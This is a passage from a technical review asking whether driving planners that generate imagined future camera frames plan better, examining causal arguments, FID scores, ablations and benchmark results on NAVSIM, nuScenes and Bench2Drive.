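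Researchers classify each other's models inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues say that DrivingGPT predicts images and actions independently, although the DrivingGPT paper's second formula conditions later actions on earlier generated images. Liu and colleagues list Epona among models that generate images before planning, whereas Shi and colleagues describe it as a transformer with two separate diffusion networks, one for the next frame and one for the trajectory. It is safer to rely on a model's formula than on its label, because the quantities to the right of the vertical bar are the ones a prediction can depend on.

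### One imagined future or several

All of these planners predict a single future, though some revise it. Drive-WM (2024) instead compared several candidate paths. This requires a video for each path and a rule for scoring what happens in it, but a predicted collision then counts directly against the path that leads to it.

The difference can be written as two probabilities. A frame that the model draws before choosing an action is a sample from

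p(future | past)

To compare paths, a planner needs

p(future | past, do(action))

The "do" comes from causal inference. It means something outside the recorded situation sets the action, whatever the driver would have chosen. Without it, p(future | past, action) describes what happened when drivers chose that action, and they usually had reasons for choosing it.

Suppose a data set contains 100 approaches to a crossing where a parked van blocks the view. In 80 of them the driver keeps speed, with a 2% risk of a crash each time. In the other 20 the driver slows down, which removes the risk but causes a short delay. Let a crash cost 1,000 and a delay cost 1. The expected costs are

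keep speed: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

slow down: 1

A planner that compares these costs slows down every time. It would do so for any crash risk above 0.1%.

By contrast, a model that samples a future and then copies the action that goes with it will sample the full-speed crossing, and so keep its speed, 80% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2. If it always picks the most likely future, it never slows down, so its average penalty rises to 20 and it drives worse than the people it learned from.

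Imagining the crash doesn't help this model either. In 1.6% of its samples, the frame would show a collision. Inverse dynamics then asks which action accompanied such a frame in the recordings:

p(keep speed | crash) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0) = 1

The model has a picture of the crash in its context and outputs the path that leads to it. To avoid the crash, some part of the system has to count the picture against that path.

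### When predicting the future changes nothing

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a general version of this result. Yu compares three ways of choosing an action:

- **Direct imitation** goes from the past to an action.
- **An imitated world-action model** goes from the past to a future, and from there to an action.
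- **Planning with a world model** takes the past and a candidate action, predicts the future, and scores it against the futures of other candidates.

For the imitated world-action model, the probability of an action is a sum over all the futures the model might draw:

Σ p(future | past) × p(action | past, future) = p(action | past)

The right-hand side is what direct imitation learns. At the crossing, the possible futures are a crash at speed (probability 0.016), a safe passage at speed (0.784) and a slow approach (0.2). Only the first two involve keeping speed, so the sum is 0.016 + 0.784 = 0.8, the share of drivers who kept speed. The intermediate picture does not change how often the model chooses each action.

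The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Both models have the same information when they drive.
- Both learn from the same recordings, without any experiments of their own.
- Both networks are flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.
- Training reaches the exact optimum for the whole population of drives, as if data were unlimited.
- The world-action model samples futures in proportion to their probability and doesn't simply pick the likeliest.

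Real planners break several of these assumptions. PWM pretrains on YouTube footage without recorded actions, which a direct imitator couldn't learn from, and no network has unlimited data. Yu stresses that predicting the future can still help in practice, through better representations, denser training signals and the use of ordinary video. An action is also easier to infer when the future is known, although on the road the model has to predict that future first. The theorem is therefore compatible with the gains in FSDrive's ablations, but it rules out the explanation that generating a future frame before acting amounts to weighing the consequences of different actions.

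Two models with the same target can also drive differently because of small errors. If the chance that they disagree is at most 1% at each decision, then by Yu's bound up to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of drives with 100 decisions could turn out differently.

Yu's equation doesn't directly cover a loop like ImagiDrive's, where the predicted frame depends on a provisional path. But any such system still maps past observations to an action, so a direct policy could in principle produce the same behaviour. The important factor is how training selects that behaviour. ImagiDrive and VLA-World both learn their final trajectory mainly from what the human driver did next, which isn't necessarily the better of two possible outcomes.

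### What the recordings leave out

A frame-first model may nevertheless contain the information needed to compare actions. If it has learned the joint probabilities exactly, Bayes' rule turns them around:

p(future | past, action) = p(future | past) × p(action | past, future) / p(action | past)

For a crash at the crossing, this gives 0.016 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.02, the original 2% risk. An engineer could fix each candidate action in turn, calculate its risks this way and choose the one with the lowest overall risk. The ordinary procedure of drawing a future and copying its action does not include this calculation.

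Even the calculation depends on the quality of the recordings. Yu lists three conditions under which the "do" can be dropped without changing the result. The recorded outcome must be the one the action would produce if the planner chose it, the recordings must include every action under consideration, and no hidden factor may influence both the driver's choice and the outcome.

The last condition often fails on the road, because a driver can see things that a front camera misses. Suppose the 20 drivers who slowed down had glimpsed a pedestrian through a side window, and half of them would have hit the pedestrian at full speed. If every car kept speed, there would be 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.5 = 11.6 crashes in 100 approaches. The risk of keeping speed estimated from the recordings would still be 2%. In this example the planner would slow down anyway, but if the recorded risk were 0.05%, it would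 keep speed and run a true risk of about 10%.

The hidden pedestrian is a problem for imitation too. A model that keeps its speed in a random 80% of approaches slows down as often as the human drivers do, but no longer on the occasions that call for it. It would crash in 0.8 × 11.6%, or about 9%, of approaches, compared with 1.6% for the human drivers. Yu's proof that the model drives like the people it copies therefore needs a further assumption, that those people acted only on information the model also has.

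Missing actions are a problem because data sets of ordinary driving contain few crashes and few of the manoeuvres that cause them. Even at the crossing, with its unrealistically high risk, 80 approaches at full speed would have a 20% chance of including no crash. A world model that accepts any trajectory as input will still produce a video for a manoeuvre absent from its training data, but the data don't determine what that video should show.

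Yu uses a two-action example to show the value of a single experiment. The recorded drivers always choose the same action, which earns 0.5. The alternative earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the recordings are identical in both. Copying the drivers loses 0.5 compared with the best choice in the first world. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.25 in either world, and no method that relies on the recordings alone can guarantee less. Trying the alternative once reveals which world is real, and the loss is zero from then on.

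For a car, such trials would have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track. Yu proposes the same kind of test for claims about consequences, starting from one situation, specifying several actions, and checking the prediction for each. A second test should check whether choosing between those predictions leads to better driving than generating one future and inferring the action from it.

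## What do the imagined frames show, and what do they miss?

An imagined frame can help a planner only with what it shows, and most of the frames described so far show little. FSDrive and VLA-World each predict a single small view about half a second ahead, and PWM predicts one second of front-camera video.

Two models from 2026 predict depth as well as images. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained the *EponaV2* model to predict the next front-camera frame, a depth map (the distance to the surface at each pixel), and a map of the cars and people in the scene. The model in *PHYSWAM* (2026), a project of the University of Southern California and two Toyota companies, generates video for three cameras, with a depth map for every frame. It generates the car's path at the same time as the video.

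| Model | Camera view | Frame size (height × width, pixels) | Frames and time ahead | Added to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDrive | Front | 128 × 192 | One, about 0.5 s | Lane dividers and 3D boxes |
| VLA-World | Any one of six | 128 × 192 | One, 0.5 s | Nothing |
| EponaV2 | Front | 512 × 1024 | One, 0.5 s | Depth and object maps |
| PhysWAM | Front and two sides | 468 × 832 front, 234 × 416 sides | Eight, up to 4 s | Depth maps |

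The choice of cameras matters most at junctions. In smaller training runs, PhysWAM scored 88.2 PDMS with three cameras and 87.1 with the front camera alone. The three-camera version led by 0.3 points on straight roads, 2.7 on left turns and 2.3 on right turns. The front-only version also had no side-camera input, so some of the gain may come from the current side views rather than the imagined ones.

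### A pedestrian ten pixels tall

The height of an object in a photograph follows from its distance:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

The front camera in nuScenes takes images 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, with a focal length of about 1,266 pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away is therefore about 1,266 × 1.7 / 30 = 72 pixels tall. If the whole image is shrunk to FSDrive's frame size, 192 pixels wide and 128 high, the pedestrian is about 10 pixels tall and 2 or 3 wide.

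The pedestrian covers roughly 26 pixels. Each visual token represents a block of 64 pixels, more than twice that area, but the figure is too tall for one block and spans at least two. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in half a second, which moves the figure 3 to 4 pixels sideways. Waiting at the kerb and stepping into the road therefore differ by less than half a block's width. Tokenization preserves this difference only if the tokenizer's codebook has entries that distinguish the two positions.

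The 3D box makes a small, distant pedestrian easier to find, but even lines one pixel wide would cover most of the figure. The box would still show the pedestrian's position but hide which way they are facing. At 10 metres, the same person is about 31 pixels tall and 8 wide, which is enough to show posture. At that distance, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has just enough room to stop if it brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, with no delay.

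The planner can still detect the pedestrian in the current camera images, but a frame of this size can show the pedestrian's next position only coarsely. The same pedestrian seen through the same lens would be 37 pixels tall and 11 wide in a frame of PhysWAM's size.

### What an FID score measures

Zeng and colleagues judge the quality of their frames by FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image-recognition network called Inception first turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. For the real images and the generated images separately, a program then calculates the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. FID is the distance between the two summaries:

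FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is 0 if both sets have the same averages and vary in the same way.

FSDrive has an FID of 10.1, compared with 15.9 for Doe-1 and 15.8 for Drive-WM. More pretraining data lowered FSDrive's FID substantially, from 29.4 without the pretraining to 16.2 with about 100,000 images and 12.7 with about 200,000. The lane-and-box training then lowered it to 10.1. Wang and colleagues report an FID of 9.8 for VLA-World.

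These scores come from frames of very different sizes. Drive-WM's frames have three times as many pixels as FSDrive's, and those of GEM, a diffusion model that scores 10.5, have 24 times as many. A small frame has less fine detail to get wrong, so GEM's score may well be more impressive than FSDrive's.

The number of images affects FID too. *PHYSWAM* reports an FID of 11.0 between recorded clips of 600 scenes and recorded clips of 600 others, even though every image was real. PhysWAM's generated clips scored 15.4 in the same kind of comparison. The score fell to 6.8 when all 1,200 generated clips were compared with recordings of the same scenes. An FID of 10.1 therefore means little unless it is compared with scores from the same procedure.

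A more serious limitation for planning is that FID never compares a generated frame with what the camera recorded at that moment. If each scene were given the real future frame of another scene, the FID would still be exactly 0. A model that returned the present frame would also score close to 0, because a street looks much the same half a second later. If a model left a cyclist out of one realistic frame and added one to another, the averages would barely change.

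### One future out of many

If a pedestrian at the kerb has a 30% chance of stepping out, a network that minimises average pixel error would draw a faint pedestrian in both places. Such predictions get blurrier further into the future because the possible positions spread out. Token prediction and diffusion avoid most of this blur by sampling one outcome. But in 70% of samples the pedestrian stays on the kerb, and those frames don't show that there was a 30% chance of the pedestrian stepping out.

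PhysWAM's results show that futures sampled from the same starting point often lead to plans of quite different quality. The researchers generated eight futures for each test scene, each with its own path. A single sample averages 91.4 PDMS. Choosing the path closest to the other seven raises this to 91.7, and always choosing the highest-scoring path would give 95.3, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. No planner could make that last choice on the road, since it requires knowing the scores in advance, and a planner that generates only one future has no others to choose from.

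### Errors in distance and motion

PhysWAM generates depth maps, so the errors in its predictions can be measured in metres. The paper compares the maps with LiDAR (laser) distance measurements that the recording car took at the same future moment. In the front view, the average error was 17.5% of the true distance at 2 seconds ahead and 23.2% at 4 seconds, or about 5 and 7 metres for a surface 30 metres away. The side views, which have half the resolution, had larger errors of 30.5% and 37.4% at 4 seconds.

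Some of this error comes from the car's own motion. If the model predicts that the car drives further than it did, everything ahead appears too close. PhysWAM generates all eight frames together, so mistakes passed from one frame to the next can't explain why the error grows over time.

The video doesn't always match the planned path either, so it can mislead anyone who treats it as a preview of the plan. In scenes where the planned path and the human driver's path differed in direction by more than 2 degrees, the video followed the planned path 67% of the time.

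Predicted frames can each look right and together show an ordinary scene, even when the way they change is physically wrong. In one failure, PhysWAM drew a stopped minivan at a constant size, as if it were driving ahead at the car's own speed. A stationary van should double in apparent width as the car closes from 20 metres to 10. The planned path suited the imagined scene, and in the simulation the car ran into the van after 3.7 seconds.

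Other mistakes are too small to notice in the imagined frames. On a tight left turn, two versions of PhysWAM generated indistinguishable views, but the full model's path clipped the inner kerb by 0.4 metres.

### Few crashes to learn from

The imagined futures may also be too safe, because recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes. The drives in nuScenes total about five and a half hours, and most motorists drive far longer than that without an accident. Dangerous scenes in such recordings usually end without a crash, so a model trained on them may predict the same ending when it continues a dangerous scene.

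*ReSim* (2025) addresses this by adding hazardous actions from a driving simulator to the training data, so the world model has examples of what bad driving leads to. A second model, Video2Reward, then estimates from the generated video how good the outcome is.

The shortage of crashes makes a bias towards safe futures likely but doesn't show how large it is. To measure it, researchers could take recordings that end in a crash, stop each one shortly before impact, and count how many of the futures generated from that point include the crash. PhysWAM's minivan example is consistent with this bias, since the model generated a future in which a hazard moved out of the way. But a version of PhysWAM with less geometric training made the opposite mistake, showing a parked van pressed against the car when it was a few metres away. Individual cases like these can't establish which error is more common.

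### Does a better-looking future lead to better decisions?

Tang and colleagues argue that predicted futures should be judged by whether they cause better driving decisions, not by how they score as video. Robotics experiments test this more directly than the driving studies do. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave various video models to agents in simulated buildings and to a simulated robot arm. The agent proposes several sequences of actions, the video model generates what would follow from each, and the agent carries out the sequence that scores best. It then observes again and repeats the process.

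In one task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or at an awkward angle, and it can move to get a better view. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 attempts without a video model, and in 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters. After Wan2.1 received extra training on what the agent would see after each action, the success rate rose to 62.6%. With SVD, a model about a tenth of Wan2.1's size, the agent reached 61.0% after the same kind of training.

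Zhang and colleagues measured visual quality with two networks that predict how people would rate an image. They also compared each generated view with the view the agent actually got after the action, a measure they call controllability. Controllability tracked the agent's success, but high visual quality didn't guarantee it. Controllability depends on more than following commands, because a model also scores lower if it draws the wrong furniture. The result may therefore reflect how well each prediction matched what happened more than how well the model followed commands. Neither FID nor ratings of appearance check that match.

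One exception is Runway Gen4, which got the best score on this task, 64.8%, even though it is a commercial model that takes text commands and had none of the extra training. A strong general video model can evidently make up for coarse control, at least in a task that mostly requires imagining a room from another angle.

The robot arm gained much less. Success rose from 44.5% to 46.5% with the best video model, which is four more successes in 200 attempts, and the models without extra training brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of predicting contact, friction and the movement of objects. Driving falls between the two tasks. Much of the view changes only because the camera moves, but the collisions a planner must avoid depend on how other things move.

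### Adding depth and objects

Xu and colleagues argue that an ordinary image contains the information a planner needs, but in a form that is hard to use. A van's distance and its paint both affect the pixels, and training a model only to reproduce images gives distance no extra weight. EponaV2 is therefore also trained to predict the next frame's depth map and a map of features from SAM 3, a network that finds objects matching a written description, here "car" and "human". Existing networks produce both training targets, so the method needs no human labels.

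For each pixel, the model predicts a depth d̂ and a confidence c. Leaving out two terms that keep edges sharp, training minimises

c × |d̂ − d| − λ log c

where d is the target depth and λ is a constant. A low confidence reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own. The best value is c = λ / |d̂ − d|, so a pixel with an expected error of 10 metres should get a tenth of the confidence of one with an error of 1 metre. An ordinary imagined frame has no such record of where it is likely to be wrong.

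The ablation used a smaller version of the model. The last column gives the percentage of scenes that pass the time-to-collision test.

| What the model learns to predict | PDMS | Time to collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 84.4 | 91.5 |
| Trajectory and image | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Trajectory and depth | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Trajectory, image and depth | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Trajectory, image, depth and objects | 86.9 | 93.5 |

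Predicting the image raises PDMS by 0.4 points, predicting depth adds 0.8 with or without the image, and predicting the object map adds another 1.3. Retraining a planner can shift its PDMS by about a point, so the first two gains could be due to chance, but the total gain of 2.5 points is less likely to be. Predicting the image alone does not improve the time-to-collision score, while predicting depth alone raises it by 1.7 points.

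EponaV2 also scored higher when it learned to predict the next frame's depth (85.2) than when it learned the present frame's depth (83.6), which was worse than learning no depth at all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic depth and object labels are imprecise, and blame this for the remaining gap to the best planners that learn from human labels. The depth and object maps are only training targets. EponaV2 plans from the internal representation that produces them, so it doesn't need to generate them while driving.

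### Tying depth to the car's motion

PhysWAM's training adds a check that its depth and its path describe the same world. The generated depth gives the distance from the future camera to a surface, and the generated path gives the position of that camera. Together they place the surface at a point in the present scene. Training penalises the distance between this point and the one given by the LiDAR measurement and the recorded path:

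error = ‖T̂ p(d̂) − T p(d)‖

Here p(d) is the point at depth d along the line of sight, T moves that point from the future camera's position into the present scene, and hats mark generated values.

If the recorded car drives 10 metres towards a wall straight ahead and the LiDAR then measures 20 metres to the wall, the wall is 30 metres from the starting point. A model that generates a movement of 12 metres and a depth of 20 metres puts the wall at 32 metres, an error of 2 metres. If it generates 12 metres and a depth of 18 metres, the error is zero, because a car that drives further should end up closer to the wall. Separate training terms still compare the path and the depth with the recording. This check penalises predictions in which a stopped van stays the same size as the car approaches, but the minivan failure shows that training with it doesn't remove the mistake entirely.

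PhysWAM scores 91.4 PDMS with the check and 89.6 without it. Without the check, the depth error in the front view at 2 seconds rises from 17.5% to 19.3%. The difference is much larger early in training. After 4,000 of the 30,000 steps, the model leaves the road in 9.7% of scenes with the check and 32.7% without it. Yet FID, the standard measure of image quality, is the same for both finished models within sampling noise, even though the check improved both the geometry and the planning.

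In the smaller training runs, a version that generated depth maps without the check scored 87.2 PDMS, slightly below the 87.5 of a version without depth maps. Adding the check raised the score to 88.2. This differs from EponaV2, where depth seemed to help by itself, but the differences in both studies are small and the PhysWAM team trained each version only once. The check also adds LiDAR measurements as a training signal. A version that used the same measurements but penalised errors in depth and movement separately would show whether linking the two matters.

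## How much better do these planners drive?

Ablations are the best evidence on this question, because two published planners usually differ in much more than their imagined frames. Five of the models described above have an ablation. Higher PDMS is better, as are lower collision rates and L2 errors.

| Model | Benchmark and measure | Baseline | What the baseline lacks | Baseline result | Full result |
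|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWM | NAVSIM v1, PDMS | PWM after video pretraining | Ten generated frames | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| PWM | nuScenes, collision rate | As above | As above | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| Uni-World VLA | NAVSIM v1, PDMS | Model started from PWM's weights, no depth input | Eight generated frames | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| ImagiDrive | NAVSIM v1, PDMS | Driving agent alone | Scene imaginer, replanning and path selection | 86.9 | 87.4 |
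| ImagiDrive | NeuroNCAP simulator, collision rate | As above | As above | 48.6% | 44.9% |
| UniDrive-WM | Bench2Drive recordings, L2 error at 3 s | Token-based version | Image generation during training | 1.13 m | 1.08 m |
| VLA-World | nuScenes, average L2 error (ST-P3) | Rest of the VLA-World pipeline | Frame generation step | 0.68 m | 0.30 m |

The full model does better in every row, with gains of 0.5 to 1.0 points on NAVSIM. But the rows test different things, and only the PWM and Uni-World VLA rows come close to isolating the effect of generating frames before planning.

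### More frames, more caution

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned PWM to generate 0, 5, 10 or 15 frames before planning. The PDMS scores were 87.3, 87.7, 88.1 and 88.0, respectively. They suspect that a short video shows too little movement to be useful, while a long one contains more errors.

With ten frames, the car stays on the road in 95.9% of scenes, up from 95.1%, a gain of about 100 of the 12,000 test scenes. The time-to-collision score rises from 94.1 to 95.4, but progress falls from 82.4 to 81.8. Zhao and colleagues infer that the frames make PWM drive more conservatively. A planner that simply slowed down would also score higher on time to collision and lower on progress, so these figures don't show whether PWM predicts particular hazards or just drives more cautiously everywhere.

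On nuScenes, the collision rate almost halves, but only from about 8 validation samples with collisions to about 4. L2 error falls only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78 metres, much as in FSDrive's ablation.

The benefit also depends on how well the model predicts frames, evidently because a planner that has learned to rely on them performs worse when they are poor. Without video pretraining, adding frames raised PWM's L2 error from 1.62 to 2.95 metres and its collision rate from 0.90% to 1.26%. With half of the pretraining data, adding frames lowered the collision rate from 0.21% to 0.14%.

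### Five ways to alternate frames and positions

Predicting frames raises Uni-World VLA's score by a full point, and unlike in PWM, progress rises along with the safety scores. But the gain depends on the model's schedule for alternating between predicting frames and planning. Liu and colleagues tested five schedules, all without depth input.

| Schedule | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| A: frames 0.1 s apart, positions 0.5 s apart, in turn | 81.2 | 88.3 |
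| B: a frame and a position every 0.1 s for one second, then the remaining positions 0.1 s apart | 77.3 | 86.1 |
| C: the same first second as B, then positions 0.5 s apart | 80.6 | 87.8 |
| D: frames 0.1 s apart, each followed by a whole second of positions | 78.4 | 85.7 |
| E: a frame and a position every 0.5 s for four seconds | 82.9 | 89.2 |
| No frames | 82.0 | 88.2 |

Schedules B, C and D score below the version with no frames, and A scores only 0.1 points above it. Liu and colleagues chose E for the final model. They attribute its success to the half-second spacing, which matches the spacing of the waypoints that NAVSIM evaluates, and D's low score to overlapping windows that give the model conflicting targets. E's frames also cover all four seconds of the plan, while the frames in A to D stop after one second. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but the longer view could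 account for some of the gain.

Picking the best of several attempts also inflates a result. If five schedules were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score would be about 0.6 points above the average. Liu and colleagues also chose the final training checkpoint by its PDMS, which adds to the inflation if they used the test scenes.

### Frames or extra attempts?

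ImagiDrive's baseline is the agent alone, which has no predicted frames and plans only once. Having several paths to choose from can help even without the frames. With PhysWAM, picking the most typical of eight paths added 0.3 points to PDMS. The frames may therefore not account for all of ImagiDrive's gain on NAVSIM, which is 0.5 points, or 0.4 with a different vision-language model as the agent.

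A further ablation on turning scenes suggests the same thing. The agent alone has a collision rate of 0.39%. With imagined frames and five rounds of planning, but without the early stopping and selection rules, the rate is still 0.39%. Adding both rules lowers it to 0.21%. The natural control would be to have the agent propose several paths from the present image alone and apply the same selection rule. The turning scenes are weak evidence in any case, because there are only 680 samples, so 0.39% is fewer than three samples and 0.21% is fewer than two.

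UniDrive-WM generates its frame after it has chosen the path, so its row shows only the effect of adding image generation to training. This addition lowered the collision rate at 3 seconds from 0.75% to 0.67% and slightly reduced L2 error.

VLA-World shows by far the largest effect, 0.38 metres, compared with 0.02 metres for the visual chain in FSDrive. The size of the effect is a reason for doubt, because without its generation step VLA-World has an error of 0.68 metres, worse than the 0.53 metres of FSDrive, a simpler system on the same base model. Dropping a reinforcement learning reward that only checks whether the model produces the right number of valid image tokens also raises the error, from 0.30 to 0.42 metres. VLA-World learns its steps as a fixed sequence, so removing one may disrupt the rest. The ablation also gives no collision rates, although the imagined frame is supposed to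 prevent collisions.

### Against planners that imagine no frames

Planners that use predicted future frames don't lead the NAVSIM ranking, which suggests that the frames don't give them a large advantage. But the ranking mixes two kinds of training. Some planners use only imitation learning, where they learn to reproduce the human driver's path. Others also use reinforcement learning, often with a reward close to the benchmark's own score, or a scorer trained to choose among many candidate paths.

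*ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners trained only by imitation learning. *INTERACT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds newer planners that learned from rewards or scores. The table combines results from both papers with Uni-World VLA's result.

| Planner | Prediction used | Training | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
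| Epona | Future video | Imitation | 97.9 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 86.2 |
| PWM | Future video | Imitation | 98.6 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| DriveLaW | Future video | Imitation | 99.0 | 96.7 | 81.3 | 89.1 |
| Uni-World VLA | Future video | Imitation | 98.7 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 89.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | None | Imitation | 98.2 | 94.7 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| MeanFuser | None | Imitation | 98.6 | 95.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| DiffRefiner | None | Imitation | 98.4 | 95.3 | 83.4 | 89.4 |
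| ForeDrive | Future latents | Imitation | 98.6 | 95.6 | 83.8 | 89.9 |
| ReCogDrive | None | Reinforcement learning | 97.9 | 94.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| DriveSuprim | None | Scored candidates | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| INTERACT | Future latents, in training | Scored candidates | 99.3 | 97.3 | 89.3 | 93.8 |
| Human driver | | | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Among the imitation planners, those that predict video don't clearly outperform those that don't. DriveLaW is 0.1 points ahead of MeanFuser, and Uni-World VLA ties with DiffRefiner. PWM, which uses only a front camera, ties with DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and LiDAR. PhysWAM scores higher than all of these, at 91.4, but it has the advantage of three cameras and LiDAR training data.

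The planners differ more in their subscores than in total PDMS. DriveLaW has fewer at-fault collisions and a better time-to-collision score than MeanFuser or DiffRefiner, but makes less progress than either. PWM differs from DiffusionDrive in the same way. This matches PWM's ablation, where adding predicted frames improved safety but reduced progress. PDMS weights progress and time to collision equally, so the gain and loss largely cancel out in the total.

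Training with rewards makes a much bigger difference than predicting frames. ReCogDrive scores 86.5 from imitation alone and 90.8 after reinforcement learning, a gain of 4.3 points. Much of this comes from progress, which rises from 80.9 to 87.3. DriveSuprim's progress is 10 points above DriveLaW's, which adds about 4 points of PDMS under the formula. This accounts for most of DriveSuprim's lead, though DriveLaW does better on both collisions and time to collision. DriveSuprim also makes more progress than the human driver. A planner optimised for the score learns to go as far as the test's rules allow, which isn't necessarily how a careful person would drive.

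Results reported under the same planner name can also differ. DriveVLA-W0 has a PDMS of 87.2 in the ForeDrive comparison and 90.2 in the INTERACT comparison, with different subscores. That three-point gap is larger than the gain from predicted frames in any of the NAVSIM ablations.

### What a difference of one point is worth

A planner's score can change by chance when it is retrained. Retraining moved the PDMS of a planner mentioned earlier by about a point, while ForeDrive varied less, scoring between 89.7 and 89.9 across three training runs. The PWM and Uni-World VLA ablations give only one result per version, so their gains of 0.8 and 1.0 points could be mostly chance if their scores vary as much as the earlier planner's, or solid if they vary as little as ForeDrive's.

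The choice of test scenes also affects the average score. Suppose a planner scores 0 in 6% of scenes and 94 in the rest, for an average of 88.4. With 12,000 independent scenes, the standard error of that average is about 0.2 points. It would be larger in practice because many scenes come from the same drives. Two versions tested on the same scenes share much of this error, so the test set is large enough to detect a one-point gain. The evidence still lacks repeated training runs.

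Results on nuScenes are less reliable, because ego status alone (the car's own speed and acceleration) is a strong clue to the car's future path there. The 2024 BEV-Planner study made this criticism widely known. In its figures, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce, the planner UniAD had an L2 error of 1.03 metres and a collision rate of 0.77%. Adding ego status as input reduced these to 0.46 metres and 0.37%. It also cut PWM's L2 error from 0.78 to 0.41 metres, about eighteen times the improvement from PWM's predicted frames.

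Ego status also narrows the differences between planners. Without it, VLA-World's collision rate by the UniAD method is 0.16% and FSDrive's is 0.40%. With it, the rates are 0.12% and 0.16%, or about 7 and 10 samples.

Even a finished model's collision rate depends on who calculates it. In their ForeDrive paper, Wang and colleagues evaluated several planners with one shared implementation of the nuScenes measures. PWM's L2 error matched the published 0.78 metres, but its collision rate was 0.16% instead of the published 0.07%. This difference of 0.09 percentage points is larger than the 0.06 points that the predicted frames contributed in PWM's ablation.

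NAVSIM v2 has had a similar problem since its maintainers corrected the code that exempts a planner from any test the human driver failed. For the INTERACT planner, Chen and colleagues report an EPDMS of 87.8 with the old code and 91.4 with the new. Their table lists World4Drive's 84.8 as an old-code score and DriveVLA-W0's 86.1 as a new-code score, but the ForeDrive table puts both in one column. A ranking that mixes the two versions can favour a planner by several points for reasons unrelated to its driving.

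### Other drivers who never respond

Liu and colleagues motivate Uni-World VLA with the examples of merging and turning left across oncoming traffic, where a slight change in the car's movement can change what other road users do. NAVSIM can't test these reactions because it replays the other road users' recorded movements.

Suppose the car needs to merge, and in the recording the driver behind left no gap. On a real road, that driver might make room if the car edged towards the lane. In the replay the driver never will, so a planner that correctly predicted the response could score worse than one that stayed in its lane. The error can also help a planner. If the recorded driver slowed down to let the human in, the gap will open for any planner, even one that had no basis for predicting it.

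The planner also never sees the result of its path. Liu and colleagues call their NAVSIM results "closed-loop", as many papers do, but the term properly means that the car moves, receives a new camera view and plans again. In a closed loop, small errors can build up, but the planner can also correct them. A predicted frame that is wrong by a few metres may matter little if the planner replaces it half a second later, or a lot if it leads to more wrong frames. Non-reactive scores don't show which of these happens.

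### Closed-loop results are few

Of the five planners with ablations, only ImagiDrive and UniDrive-WM have closed-loop results, all from simulators. No road test supports the gains in the first table.

ImagiDrive was tested in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator built on nuScenes that stages dangerous encounters. Adding imagined frames and replanning lowered the collision rate from 78.5% to 74.0% in frontal encounters, from 30.0% to 26.8% in side encounters and from 37.2% to 33.8% with stationary obstacles. The average fell by 3.7 percentage points. With a weaker vision-language model as the agent, the average fell by 7.3 points, from 66.8% to 59.5%. These results are the clearest signs that the complete method helps when the car's decisions affect what happens next, although the baseline again lacks both replanning and imagined frames. Using a stronger agent made a bigger difference than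 adding the method. Replacing the weaker vision-language model with the stronger one, without imagined frames in either case, lowered the average collision rate by 18 points.

UniDrive-WM was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator that cover 44 kinds of interactive situation. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. The token-based UniDrive-WM has a driving score of 79.2 and completes 124 routes without failure, compared with 77.7 and about 120 routes for ORION, the planner it builds on. ORION is close to a version of UniDrive-WM without image generation, since their L2 errors at 3 seconds are almost identical.

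Four routes are too few to separate a real gain from luck. If each route were an independent trial with a success rate of about 55%, distinguishing a gain of 2 percentage points from chance would take roughly 5,000 routes per version. Comparing versions on the same routes reduces that number, but success rates remain noisy. *TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) trained several variants of its planner twice and tested them on 120 Bench2Drive routes. The differences in driving score could be distinguished from chance, but those in success rate could not.

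Bench2Drive also gives a direct reason to distrust L2 error. On its recordings, the planner DriveTransformer has an average L2 error of 0.62 metres, lower than ORION's 0.68. But in closed-loop driving, DriveTransformer completes 35% of the routes and ORION completes 55%.

Planners that generate no future images also rank highest there. Fang and colleagues list a driving score of 89.2 and a success rate of 70% for SparseDriveV2, and 91.5 and 75% for their own TrajWAM, which predicts future latents only during training. The better of UniDrive-WM's two versions has 79.3 and 56%. These systems differ in too many ways for the gap to be evidence against generating frames, but the scores show that a planner can handle interactive situations well without it.

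### Do averages hide the gains that matter?

Supporters of imagined frames can argue that the frames help in the few scenes where another road user is about to do something important, and that averaging over thousands of ordinary scenes makes this benefit look smaller.

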